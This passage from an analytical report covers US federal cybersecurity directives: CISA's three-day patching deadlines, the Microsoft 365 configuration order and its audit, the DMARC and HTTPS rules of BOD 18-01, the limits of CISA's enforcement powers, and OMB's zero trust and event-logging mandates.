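Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace today. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Butera said CISA had discussed the new time frames with a few agencies beforehand, but CISA has not published what they said.

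The Internal Revenue Service's trouble meeting its 30-day limit for critical flaws gives some support to the doubters. A CISA order alone is unlikely to get such an agency to patch in three days. It might do better when only a few flaws are urgent, but only if it can identify them quickly.

The three days are calendar days, so a flaw that CISA lists on a Friday evening must be fixed by Monday. According to CIQ, the three days start when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine and updates its dashboard, whichever comes first, even if no patch exists. Listed flaws should have some remedy, since CISA requires one for inclusion in its catalog, but an unlisted flaw can also have a three-day deadline and may not have a fix yet. Wiley Rein points out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

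The check for a break-in takes up much of the available time. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out CISA's recommended schedule, which begins when the flaw enters the catalog. Within two hours, staff should decide whether they need to investigate and call in a response team. Over the rest of the first day, they should copy evidence from the machine, install the patch and start containing any intruder. They copy the evidence first because some traces exist only in the machine's memory and vanish when it powers off. Staff should spend the second day looking for stolen data or signs that an intruder has moved to other machines, and the third writing a report with a timeline and recommendations. A large department with a round-the-clock security team could plausibly do all this, but a small agency with a handful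 of technical staff would probably need outside help.

Agencies also need the four facts before they can look up a deadline. CISA intends to publish three of them for every flaw, but Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, calculated that CISA had rated only 45.8% of known flaws when the directive came out. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, he wrote that agencies would have to assess the rest themselves. VulnCheck sells ratings for the missing flaws, so it benefits from drawing attention to the gap. The gap may also matter less than it seems, because many of the unrated flaws are probably in old software that agencies no longer run.

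To establish the remaining fact, public exposure, an agency needs an accurate inventory, which many lack. CISA (2026) told agencies to identify and tag every publicly exposed machine and to confirm their internet addresses and domain names each quarter. If an administrator accidentally exposes a server between these quarterly checks, the three-day deadline would apply to a machine that the agency's staff still believe is internal.

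### Carrying the deadlines into contracts

CISA's directives also cover systems that companies run for agencies but, like OMB's memoranda, do not bind the companies themselves. Under BOD 22-01, a commercial supplier was supposed to tell its agency customer about any listed flaws it had not fixed, and the agency then reported them to CISA.

BOD 26-04 requires agencies to review their contracts and determine what changes they need to comply. Suppose a contract gives a supplier 30 days to install critical patches. If the supplier installs one in 20 days, it has met the contract, but the agency has missed a three-day deadline by 17 days. To prevent this, the agency must find the contracts that cover its systems, compare their patching terms with the new table, and negotiate changes where they fall short. The supplier may reasonably want more money for keeping staff on call over weekends.

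Wiley Rein expects contracting officers to start writing the new requirements into contracts and statements of work. Cloud companies have a more direct obligation, because FedRAMP (2026) is making its matching rules mandatory by December 7, 2026.

### The first six months

CISA required agencies to start revising their patching policies immediately, update their procedures for common flaws within 60 days (by August 9), and meet the full set of deadlines within 180 days (by December 7).

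CISA set three-day due dates for listed flaws before December. On June 16, less than a week after issuing the directive, it listed a flaw in an editing tool for Joomla, a system for building websites. It gave agencies until June 19 to fix the flaw, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Adds Joomla JCE CVE-2026-48907 to KEV Amid Active Scans*. In August, it gave them three days to fix an old flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software.

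The PHP flaws were a much larger test. CISA listed them on the evening of Monday, October 26, and ordered civilian agencies to patch by Thursday. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that it was unclear how many federal systems use PHP, so people outside government could not easily tell how much work the order involved. The scanning company Censys counted 42 million internet-facing PHP services worldwide and found that more than 10 million had been patched since October 21. Roughly three-quarters remained unpatched almost a week after the fix came out.

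It was also unclear whether any attacks had succeeded when CISA set the deadline. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, had reported successful attacks and then withdrawn the claims. Greig found thousands of failed attempts but no confirmed success, and CISA declined to describe its evidence. On the same day, however, Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that some attacks had worked.

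CISA did not first have to confirm that an attack had succeeded, because its rules count attempted attacks as exploitation. This is sensible for a flaw that could give strangers control of a web server, since waiting for a confirmed victim would use up the time agencies need to patch. But failed attempts alone can then trigger a three-day deadline, and such deadlines will become more common now that attackers can easily automate their attempts.

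By early December, CISA did not appear to have published figures on how many agencies met the August milestone, patched PHP on time or were ready for December 7.

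## Orders to adopt fixed settings and the limits of CISA's authority

A patch fixes a mistake in software, but intruders can also get in through software that works as designed if an administrator has left an unsafe option on. In December 2024, CISA ordered civilian agencies to change dozens of such options in Microsoft 365, the email, file storage and chat package common in federal offices. The order, *BOD 25-01*, cites recent break-ins that resulted from badly configured cloud services.

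The settings come from Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA), a project CISA started after the SolarWinds attack, in which spies reached several agencies through a supplier's software updates. CISA publishes a SCuBA baseline for each product it covers, marking recommended settings with "should" and compulsory ones with "shall". When CISA issued the order, Microsoft 365 was the only product with a final baseline.

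The order applies to each of an agency's "tenants", which are its own walled-off parts of a cloud service, each with separate accounts and settings. A large department can have several. Agencies had to list their tenants by February 21, 2025, run CISA's assessment tool on each one by April 25, and adopt every mandatory setting by June 20. A new tenant needs the settings before an official can sign its authorization to operate.

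In 2025, the list of required configurations for CISA's *BOD 25-01* had 51 settings, 20 of which dealt with sign-in and administrators' accounts. Some were familiar, such as multifactor login for all users. Less obvious settings required that passwords never expire, that each tenant have between two and eight top-level administrators, and that staff be unable to exchange messages with Skype users.

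### One setting, from order to test result

The first entry on the list is "Legacy authentication SHALL be blocked." Older email programs log in with only a username and password and can't handle a second check. If a tenant still accepts these logins, someone with a stolen password can use an old program to bypass the multifactor login that the agency thinks protects everyone.

An administrator would start by searching the sign-in records for people and machines that still log in the old way, such as an office scanner that emails documents. After replacing or reconfiguring them, the administrator creates a rule in Microsoft's sign-in service that refuses old-style logins. The administrator then runs CISA's tool, ScubaGear, which reads the tenant's settings through Microsoft's interfaces and compares them with the baseline. According to the implementation guidance for CISA's *BOD 25-01*, a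 compulsory setting shows up green if it is in place and red if it is missing. Gray means the tool can't read the setting, so someone has to check it by hand.

If the agency can't do without the scanner, the official who authorizes the system may accept the risk. Staff then record the exception in ScubaGear's configuration file with a reason and an optional end date, and ScubaGear reports the setting as "omitted" instead of failed. Agencies can also record an exception when they haven't bought the license that a setting needs, because CISA does not require them to buy more licenses. CISA warns that omissions can create blind spots.

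Agencies can let CISA run the tool for them, set up their own automatic reports, or upload a results file every quarter. A quarterly file shows only how the tenant was configured on the day of the test. An administrator could undo a setting the next morning, and CISA might not find out for three months. The results also depend on the agency's own list of tenants. Tenants used mainly for testing are exempt, and CISA's compliance figures leave out any tenant the agency marked as out of scope.

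A setting can pass the check and still provide little protection. One required setting blocks messages containing Social Security or credit card numbers. The EPA had such a filter switched on, but most of its auditors' test emails still got through.

### What the inspector general found

The Homeland Security inspector general published an audit of the directive in September 2026. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the required settings by the June 2025 deadline, and 78 still had not in February 2026. The inspector general wrote that compliance "had not improved", although by these figures the number of compliant agencies had risen from 14 to 24.

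An agency counted as compliant only if it had implemented every compulsory setting, so the figures could reflect either widespread neglect or many agencies missing just a few settings. If each agency had a 96% chance of having any one setting in place, independently of the others, only about one agency in eight would have all 51, which is close to the 14 of 102 that met the deadline. Real failures probably cluster in the same agencies, so this calculation shows only that agencies could have done well despite the low headline figure. Starks does not report how many settings agencies missed, their reasons, or whether an agency with approved exceptions counted as compliant.

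Some of the missing settings were important. The inspector general's examples included blocking outdated logins, enforcing multifactor login and protecting personal information. An agency with 50 of the 51 settings could still be easy to break into if the missing one was multifactor login.

The inspector general blamed the results on CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. CISA did not respond to the report. An earlier directive, BOD 18-01, can help test this explanation, because CISA had no more power then and much more is known about what agencies did.

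### An order whose results anyone could check

Homeland Security issued *BOD 18-01* in October 2017 to secure agencies' websites and email. The directive gave agencies 120 days to make all their public websites use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a site and its visitors, and to switch off several outdated forms of encryption.

The email rules dealt with forgery. Without safeguards, a stranger can send a message that appears to come from irs.gov. To prevent this, an agency can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail and attach a cryptographic signature to each message. A receiving mail service checks whether either one matches the address that the reader sees. It then looks up the agency's DMARC record, a short public entry that specifies whether to deliver messages that fail the check, send them to the junk folder, or reject them.

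Agencies had 90 days to publish a DMARC record at the weakest level and a year to move to "reject". At the weakest level, an agency gets reports on who is sending mail in its name. The agency can use these reports to find legitimate senders, such as a contractor that mails its newsletters, before it starts blocking mail.

These records are public because mail services around the world must be able to read them. Agari and Proofpoint, two companies that sold DMARC services to the government, published regular counts. The figures below come from Nextgov's *Even without full compliance, DHS happy with email hygiene mandate* (2018), eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*, MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC* and SecurityWeek (2018).

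| Date | Federal domains with any DMARC record | Federal domains that reject forged email |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 (order issued) | 18% | Under 10% |
| January 2018 (first deadline) | 63% | 15% |
| Mid-2018 | 81% | 52% |
| October 2018 (final deadline) | No count | 74% |

Even a public setting can be hard to count. Agari's figure for January 2018 was 63%, but Proofpoint's was 47%.

The directive looks much worse by the inspector general's all-or-nothing standard. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) used Homeland Security scans from May 2019, seven months after the final deadline. Across all domains, compliance with each requirement ranged from 83% to 99%, but only six of 83 agencies (7%) met every requirement on every domain. Since October 2018, three agencies had reached full compliance and three others had lost it, which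 can happen when an agency launches a new website without the right settings.

About eight months after BOD 25-01's deadline, 24% of agencies were in full compliance, so by this measure it has done better than BOD 18-01. The comparison is rough because agencies had many more places to fail under BOD 18-01. One agency in GAO's sample had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. Still, the comparison shows that agencies can improve a lot even when very few of them comply fully.

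### Why the email and web rules spread

The directive doesn't account for all of the improvement. In June 2015, OMB had ordered agencies to adopt HTTPS by December 2016. Federal News Network reported that 78% of federal websites already used it in September 2017, the month before BOD 18-01.

Use of DMARC may also have been growing before the directive. The Online Trust Alliance, part of the Internet Society, found that the number of top agencies with valid DMARC records nearly doubled between May and October 2017. The group credited the directive with a "virtual overnight improvement", but Homeland Security issued it only on October 16, so some of the growth probably came earlier.

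The evidence that the directive mattered is better for the following months. By Agari's count, the share of federal domains with a DMARC record more than tripled in three months. By mid-2018, 81% of federal domains had one, while 67% of Fortune 500 companies still had no DMARC policy. Large companies may find DMARC harder to adopt because they often send mail through many outside services, whereas some federal domains send no mail at all. Even so, the gap is too wide for a general trend toward DMARC to explain on its own.

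Publicity may have helped. In October 2018, the Washington Examiner's *DHS must hold agencies accountable for failure to comply with email security* reported that 13 of 25 domains run by the Executive Office of the President had no DMARC, and that 25 of the Commerce Department's 52 domains were also unprotected. Reporters can't check most of the settings in BOD 25-01 this way, because only four of the 51 are in public records. One of those four is the "reject" rule that agencies were supposed to adopt by 2018.

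But the tasks that outsiders can see also tend to be simpler, so it is hard to tell how much publicity contributed. Two other directives from the same period suggest that difficulty matters a lot. In 2017, Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove software from the Russian security company Kaspersky. Outsiders couldn't check, but within seven months every agency had reported that it had removed the software or never had it. This was a small job, and 10 of the 12 agencies that GAO sampled had found none.

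A 2016 order on firewalls and other network devices was much harder to carry out, because many of the devices were too old to fix and needed replacing. Agencies had 45 days but took about two years. Homeland Security then reported, based on what agencies told it, that every agency had finished. When GAO checked 12 agencies, two could not show that they had done the work.

Parts of BOD 18-01 were also outside agencies' control. More than 50 agencies used email providers that did not let them turn off 3DES, an outdated form of encryption. Homeland Security granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline. Officials at the General Services Administration told GAO that nobody had consulted them about suppliers before the order came out.

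The email rules improved security, but only in a narrow way. A security executive told eWEEK that irs.gov had been one of the most forged domains in the world and that mail services could now block the fakes more reliably. But DMARC protects only the exact domain, so a criminal can still register a similar domain or send mail from a hijacked account. Small Wars Journal's *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace* criticized the directive, arguing that DMARC does not solve phishing and that attackers routinely get around it.

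### What happens to an agency that misses a deadline

Federal law requires agencies to comply with directives, as DHS (2017) noted when it announced BOD 18-01. The law makes DHS responsible for "developing and overseeing the implementation" of directives (LegalFix, *§ 3553. Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*), but gives it no way to punish an agency. Jeanette Manfra, then a senior CISA official, said CISA couldn't impose fines and that "we're not going to kick some federal agency off the Internet".

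Her remark appears in FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019), which also quotes Ari Schwartz, a White House cybersecurity official when Congress was writing the laws behind CISA's directives. "No one goes to FISMA jail," Schwartz said. Policymakers had considered penalties but decided most would backfire. OMB's influence over budgets is the strongest threat available, but cutting the budget of an agency that can't afford to replace old systems makes it less able to comply. Giving the agency extra money would help, but other agencies might then learn to miss deadlines to get funds.

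OMB can still use its budget powers in a more targeted way. In March 2019, Homeland Security suggested that OMB examine whether agencies were using their available funds to carry out the directives and provide more where needed. OMB then contacted agencies that had listed a lack of money as an obstacle.

Schwartz thought pressure from Congress would work better than new legal powers, because senior officials who don't normally deal with security pay attention when a committee asks why they haven't complied. Manfra made a similar point about regular reports, saying that a security chief who can show the agency's leaders a poor score from Homeland Security is more likely to get their support.

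A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that Homeland Security found in its scans, and the department sent each agency a weekly report. GAO found that the median time to fix a flaw fell from 16 days in the first year to six in the second, without any fines. It rose to 11 days in the fourth year, which officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown.

### Whether CISA should have stronger powers

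The inspector general's finding that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" is the most prominent recent argument for giving it stronger powers. It is unclear whether the lack of authority caused the missed deadlines. OMB has more power over agencies than CISA does, but most of the agencies that GAO reviewed had not met all of OMB's requirements for listing networked devices either. OMB might have done better if it had used its budget powers, but CISA would gain little from a legal power that officials were reluctant to use.

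In 2019, a House committee staff member told FCW that GAO's review of the directives might lead to a bill, but that the bill would run into disputes over which committees were in charge. GAO's four recommendations mostly concerned how Homeland Security ran its own program, such as consulting other bodies earlier and checking more of what agencies reported. None called for stronger powers. The department had also completed only 73 of the 142 security assessments of the government's most critical systems that it was supposed to do in fiscal 2019.

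In a June 2026 executive order published in the Federal Register, President Trump told CISA to issue more directives and other guidance within 30 days, in consultation with OMB and other White House officials.

The main argument for leaving the final decision with each agency is that its head is legally responsible for both its security and its work, and knows better than CISA what a change might break. A benefits office that rejects unverified email too early could block its own messages to the people it serves. Many agencies were wary of directives from the start. Gabriel Taran, a Homeland Security lawyer, recalled that some did not think it right "for one entity to direct others".

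Central orders can also be wrong. Officials at NIST told GAO that Homeland Security often contacted them only a week or two before issuing an order and did not always use their technical comments. If CISA had been able to fine agencies in 2018, it could have fined more than 50 of them for using 3DES even though their email suppliers gave them no choice.

An agency head who accepts a risk may not be the one who suffers from it. An intruder who takes over an account at one agency can use it to send convincing emails to staff at another, and people whose records leak had no say in accepting the risk. CISA has a stronger case for overriding an agency when a failure would harm others than when it would mostly disrupt the agency's own work.

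BOD 25-01 is a compromise between these positions. CISA chooses the settings, but an agency official can decline one by accepting the risk and explaining why. An agency that has neither adopted a setting nor recorded an exception therefore has little excuse. CISA could press such agencies harder under its existing powers, for instance by requiring an end date for every exception and telling Congress which agencies have unexplained gaps. The directive required CISA to send OMB a progress report by December 2025, nine months before the inspector general published the audit.

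## Zero trust and event logging as targets with fixed dates

OMB has also set dates for changes much larger than installing a patch or changing a setting, which have an obvious end. In August 2021, it gave agencies two years to record activity on their systems in enough detail to investigate a break-in, a practice called event logging. In January 2022, it gave them until September 30, 2024, to reach a first set of goals in moving to zero trust. Both requirements carried out Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack.

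Only three of 23 large civilian agencies met the logging deadline. The federal chief information officer reported that the large agencies had met more than 90% of the initial zero trust goals. Two years later, auditors found that most large agencies' zero trust plans still did not follow federal guidance.

### One login under the old design and the new

In the older design, called perimeter security, an agency puts its defenses at the edge of its network and mostly trusts whoever is inside. For example, an analyst at a benefits agency who works from home connects her laptop to the office network through a program called a virtual private network (VPN), using her password and a six-digit code from her phone. Her laptop can then reach the case files she needs, but also the payroll server and other offices' shared drives.

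A thief can send the analyst a link to a fake copy of the login page. When she enters her password and code, the thief's software passes them to the real page before the code expires. Attackers can fully automate this attack and run it cheaply at scale, according to OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), the published text of M-22-09. Once logged in, the thief has the same network access as the analyst and can look for a poorly protected machine to take over next.

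Under zero trust, the analyst goes to the web address of the case-file application without logging in to the network. The application sends her to the agency's central sign-in service, where she uses her government identity card or a security key. Both methods are "phishing-resistant" because the card or key produces a response that works only on the genuine site, leaving her no code to give away.

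Her identity is only part of the check. GAO's *Secret Service Has Made Progress Toward Zero Trust Architecture, but Work Remains* (2022), following a NIST design, describes software called a policy decision point that combines facts about her role, her past behavior, her device and current threats. It might confirm that she is allowed to open case files and that her laptop has the latest patches. A second piece of software, the policy enforcement point, then opens a connection to that one application. If she starts downloading thousands of files at midnight, the agency's software can make her log in again, limit what she sees or cut her off.

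A thief may still get in, for instance by planting malicious software on the analyst's laptop. Zero trust designers assume that this will happen sooner or later, or already has. The thief could read the analyst's case files but would face a separate check at the payroll server. Phishing-resistant login should make break-ins rarer, and the separate checks should limit the damage from the rest, but only if the agency puts checks in front of nearly everything. An old payroll server that accepts any connection from the office network would be as exposed as before.

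### What OMB asked for by September 2024

OMB grouped its tasks into the five areas of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, which CISA drafted in June 2021 and revised in April 2023. Agencies can use the model to rate themselves on dozens of functions, from "traditional" to "optimal". Eric Mill, a White House adviser who helped draft the memorandum, said agencies needed "specific and very tangible" steps as well as broader architectural changes, according to AFCEA's *Federal Zero Trust Policy Implementation*. The table separates the specific steps from the broader changes.

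| Area | Tasks with a clear end | Work that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Require phishing-resistant login for staff and contractors; stop forcing regular password changes | Base each permission on the user, the device and the data |
| Devices | Install software that detects attacks on laptops and servers | Keep a complete inventory of devices |
| Networks | Encrypt internal web traffic and, where possible, the lookups that turn web names into addresses | Divide the network into isolated parts |
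| Applications | Make one internal application safe to use over the public internet | Test every application as an attacker would |
| Data | Log attempts to decrypt data stored in commercial clouds | Label sensitive data and automatically restrict access to it |

Some of the tasks extended earlier orders. BOD 18-01 already required agencies to encrypt traffic to their public websites, and OMB now required them to encrypt internal traffic too. Other tasks reversed old practices. OMB gave agencies a year to drop rules that forced staff to change passwords regularly or include special characters, because such rules lead people to choose weaker passwords. CISA's later rule that Microsoft 365 passwords never expire is consistent with this change.

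The application task tested the whole design on a small scale. Within a year, each agency had to choose a moderate-impact system that staff could not reach from the internet and make it fully usable over the internet without a VPN. To do this safely, the agency needed strong login, monitoring and enforced access rules, at least for that system. OMB suggested practicing on a low-impact system first.

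Agencies had to do much less by the deadline on isolation, the part of zero trust that limits how far an intruder can get. They only had to write a plan for dividing up their networks and begin carrying it out. An agency could therefore complete every task on time and still have a network that an intruder could move around freely. OMB acknowledged this by calling the memorandum "a starting point, not a comprehensive guide".

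OMB also gave agencies little time to get funding. Within 60 days, each agency had to submit an implementation plan and a budget estimate for fiscal 2024. For 2022 and 2023, it had to find the money internally or apply to sources such as the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Fiscal 2024, the last year before the deadline, was thus the first year for which an agency could request money specifically for the plan.

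### The completion figures and what auditors could confirm

In September 2024, weeks before the deadline, federal chief information officer Clare Martorana said the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range" on the strategy's initial goals. She said the completion rate across all agencies had risen from 81% to 87%, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades*.

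MeriTalk noted that Martorana did not define the goals precisely. If OMB counted each task equally, an agency would have earned as much credit for naming a zero trust coordinator, which OMB required within 30 days, as for giving 50,000 employees phishing-resistant logins. The figures probably came from the agencies' own reports, and no auditor appears to have confirmed them.

OMB asked agencies for updated zero trust plans by November 7, 2024, with particular attention to their most valuable systems. Brandy Sanchez, who led CISA's zero trust work, said the plans would bring some "accountability" but that the aim was "not to grade agencies".

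Two years later, the widest audit, GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), examined zero trust planning at 22 large civilian agencies. Almost all had a plan, but as of August 2026 only five had addressed the OMB and NIST guidance that GAO selected for its test, which covered project planning as well as zero trust. The other 17 cited reasons including limited staff and money. GAO made 40 recommendations to them. Thirteen of the agencies agreed, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

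*Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists the five as the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration, Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. The headline is misleading because GAO assessed the agencies' plans rather than what they had installed. A good plan is weak evidence of good security. Veterans Affairs, for example, is among the five despite its long list of repeat audit findings. An agency with a poor plan may also have made progress, and GAO noted that agencies were still putting zero trust in place on their systems.

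The Secret Service's response to a 2022 GAO review shows that fixing a plan is much easier than fixing a network. The agency wrote its zero trust plan before OMB issued M-22-09, so the plan left out some required actions, including some that staff were already working on. The agency had also not met a longstanding OMB requirement to move its public-facing systems to IPv6, the newer internet address system. In November 2022, GAO recommended that the agency fix both problems. GAO confirmed the updated plan two months later, but as of January 2026 the Secret Service still had not provided enough evidence that it had finished the move to IPv6.

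### Which tasks spread and which lagged

Attack-detection software, which monitors laptops, phones and servers and can respond to attacks automatically, spread fastest. All 23 large civilian agencies had chosen a product by March 2023, and by August, 16 of them reported having it on at least 80% of their devices, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). In May 2024, the White House's cyber office put coverage at 92% of federal devices. Coverage was easy to count, and CISA helped agencies without a product buy one.

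Phishing-resistant login also spread, but the published figures are vaguer. The White House's cyber office reported that the "vast majority" of agencies had made progress, but "progress" could mean anything from a pilot project to full coverage. The claim should be read with caution because the audit of Microsoft 365 settings found that some agencies had not enforced multifactor login there.

Agencies made less progress on inventories. OMB wanted a list of every device by the 2024 deadline, but two years later some large agencies still had no list of their networked equipment.

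Data was the slowest area. Before an agency can restrict access to sensitive documents automatically, it has to find them among millions of emails, shared files and old databases. OMB warned in a footnote that searching only for nine digits in a row would not reliably find Social Security numbers. The EPA's email filter searched for keywords as well, but that did not solve the problem.

The government's own guidance on data was also late. OMB ordered a working group to write a data security guide, and more than 30 agencies and departments helped. Biometric Update's *US federal agencies shift focus from perimeter to data* reported the resulting 42-page draft only after the September 2024 deadline had passed. In the meantime, OMB had asked agencies only for an initial set of document categories, so they could finish their data tasks before knowing the full approach.

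Sanchez attributed the uneven progress to the products available. Agencies had done well on identity, devices and networks because they could buy ready-made products, she said. There were fewer products for data and applications, and those didn't work well with agencies' existing tools. Sean Connelly, who led zero trust work at CISA before joining the security company Zscaler, blamed old mainframes and data centers, some holding decades-old data.

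### The memorandum's standing in 2026

M-22-09 still appears to be in force, but its deadline has passed and OMB does not appear to have set another. In August 2025, Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said at a security conference that the Biden administration's timeline "has since lapsed" but "the foundational expectations remain", Cybersecurity Dive reported. His remarks expressed intent but did not give agencies a new instruction.

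OMB has since canceled other security memoranda from the same period. In January 2026, it rescinded two on software security, M-22-18 and M-23-16 (Hickey, 2026, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*), and in May it rescinded its logging order. But the new logging order requires CISA's technical guidance to match the Zero Trust Maturity Model, which suggests that OMB still expects agencies to use a zero trust design. In November, GAO was still judging agencies' plans against OMB's zero trust guidance.

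Without a date, an agency that hasn't finished can't be judged late or on time. Its officials can still cite the memorandum to justify a budget request, but they can no longer cite a deadline.

### The Defense Department's separate target

The Defense Department has its own zero trust deadline of 2027. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, Congress told the department's chief information officer and the head of Cyber Command to develop a zero trust strategy, principles and an architecture. These had to cover classified networks and weapon systems as well as office computers. Each part of the department then had a year to submit a plan.

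The audits so far have concentrated on those documents. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance* (April 2025) examined whether the department had produced the strategy, principles, architecture and plans as the law required. Such an audit can show that the department produced the documents, but not that intruders would find it harder to operate on its networks.

GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) looked at 24 major business systems for work such as health care, payroll and logistics. Four had no plan to put zero trust in place by the 2027 deadline. GAO lists the other 20 as "implementing zero trust architecture", based on questionnaires that the program offices filled in as of March 2025. "Implementing" could therefore cover both a program that had written a plan and one that was nearly finished.

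### Event logging

A log is a record of what happens on a system. In the earlier example, it might show that the analyst's account logged in from an unfamiliar address at 2:14 a.m., opened 3,000 case files and then tried to reach the payroll server. Investigators need such records to work out how an intruder got in, where they went and whose data they took. If an agency deletes its logs after a month but discovers a break-in six months after it happened, it may never learn these things.

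OMB's 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, sorted log records into tiers by how useful they are for detecting threats and set a deadline for each tier. GAO counted how many of the 23 large civilian agencies had reached each tier by August 2023.

| Tier | What the agency must log | Deadline | Agencies at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Has not met all the most critical requirements | None | 17 |
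| 1, basic | The most critical records | August 27, 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Critical and intermediate records | February 27, 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All required records | August 27, 2023 | 3 |

Three agencies reached tier 3: Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that began before the memorandum. Agriculture, for example, had already been combining its security monitoring centers under a 2018 order.

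The count makes the other agencies look worse than they were, because OMB scored the tiers all-or-nothing. If a single system fell short of tier 1, the whole agency was at tier 0. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98% of the tier 1 requirements and was still at tier 0. The count of agencies that adopted CISA's Microsoft 365 settings has the same weakness.

Of the 20 agencies that missed the deadline, seven expected to reach tier 3 between fiscal 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no updated date. One agency estimated it would need more than nine years unless it got extra money for contractors.

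Seventeen agencies cited a lack of money or other resources, and the same number said they needed more storage. One official said his agency collected about 7 terabytes of log data a day and kept it for a year. Full compliance, he said, would mean collecting 70 terabytes a day, which would increase a year of logs from about 2,600 terabytes to about 26,000. One agency expected to need a team three times as large to manage and analyze the extra data. Twelve agencies had technical problems, such as old systems that were hard to fit into the new scheme.

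GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully carry out the logging requirements. In May 2026, almost three years after the deadline, GAO still listed all 19 recommendations as open because none of the agencies had given it enough evidence that they had finished.

These logging results cast doubt on the zero trust completion figures, because M-22-09 includes logging under M-21-31 among its data tasks. If nearly all the large agencies still couldn't show in 2026 that they had met the logging requirements, they can't all have fully completed the zero trust tasks in 2024. OMB may have left logging out of its percentages or given agencies credit for partial work.

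### What OMB changed in May 2026

OMB rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026, and replaced it with M-26-14. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) wrote that M-21-31 had improved agencies' basic abilities. But he said some of its requirements, such as keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", had proved neither workable nor worth the cost for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) also reported that the data had become expensive to keep and that agencies needed new tools to make sense of it.

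The new order requires agencies to collect logs both to spot suspicious activity as it happens and to investigate break-ins afterward. CISA had 90 days, until August 20, 2026, to publish a technical guide called a reference architecture. Agencies have 90 days from its publication to write a plan, 120 to reach level 1 of a new maturity scale, 180 to reach level 2 and 320 to reach level 3. If CISA published the guide on its due date, agencies must reach level 1 by December 18, 2026, and level 3 by July 6, 2027.

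Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level, which fixes the worst flaw in the old scoring. An agency with 98% of its systems at level 1 can report 98% instead of zero. Each system still gets the lowest of its scores on five elements, such as log retention, so an agency can't offset short retention with good encryption.

The scale also allows for gaps. To reach level 3, an agency must have at least 90% of a system's devices and software in its inventory and usable logs for 90% of what the inventory lists. It could therefore reach level 3 with logs for as little as 81% of the system. An agency also can't be sure it has listed 90% of its devices without estimating how many it has missed.

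Vought's memorandum is inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs searchable. One appendix sets a minimum of six months, but the maturity scale requires only three months at level 3 and six at level 4, which has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet every deadline on the scale and still fall short of the six-month minimum.

Agencies have 320 days to reach level 3, less than half the two years allowed by the old order. Officials had told GAO that even two years was too short to secure money for staff, software and tools. Agencies have a better starting point than in 2021 and no longer need to store as much. In 2024, CISA and Microsoft also made more detailed Microsoft logs available to all agencies for free. But an agency that was still at tier 0 for lack of money could easily miss the new dates too.

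Nick Leiserson, who worked in the Biden White House's cyber office, objected that OMB canceled the old order immediately, although CISA's guide would take up to 90 days and agencies' plans another 90. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, he argued that agencies would have a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more, and that "moving from that to nothing is not ideal". John Harmon of Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, praised the flexibility the new order gives agencies. Leiserson's objection seems right, since OMB could have kept the old requirements in force until CISA published the new guide.

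### Whether an architecture can have a deadline

Critics of dated targets argue that an agency can never finish a zero trust architecture, because it keeps adding systems and attackers keep changing their methods. Officials in charge of the effort partly agreed. Martorana said zero trust "is not a destination", and Robert Costello, chief information officer of CISA's cybersecurity division, said it was "very hard to grade an entire organization" on zero trust because an organization's systems are at such different stages.

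This is a good argument against setting a date for "adopting zero trust", but a weaker one against M-22-09, because OMB attached the date mostly to particular tasks. An agency can finish requiring phishing-resistant login or encrypting its internal web traffic. The problem arose when officials combined these tasks with open-ended work and reported a single percentage, which made agencies seem close to completing all of it.

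The complaint that products don't work together is more serious, because zero trust depends on combining information. OMB told agencies to consider at least one fact about a user's device before granting access. If an agency's sign-in service can't exchange data with another company's device-monitoring software, the agency can run both and still let a compromised laptop in. Sanchez wanted to "put the onus back" on the companies to fix this. A deadline may make the problem worse if agencies rush to buy whatever is available in each area, but it also gives companies a reason to build products that meet the government's requirements.

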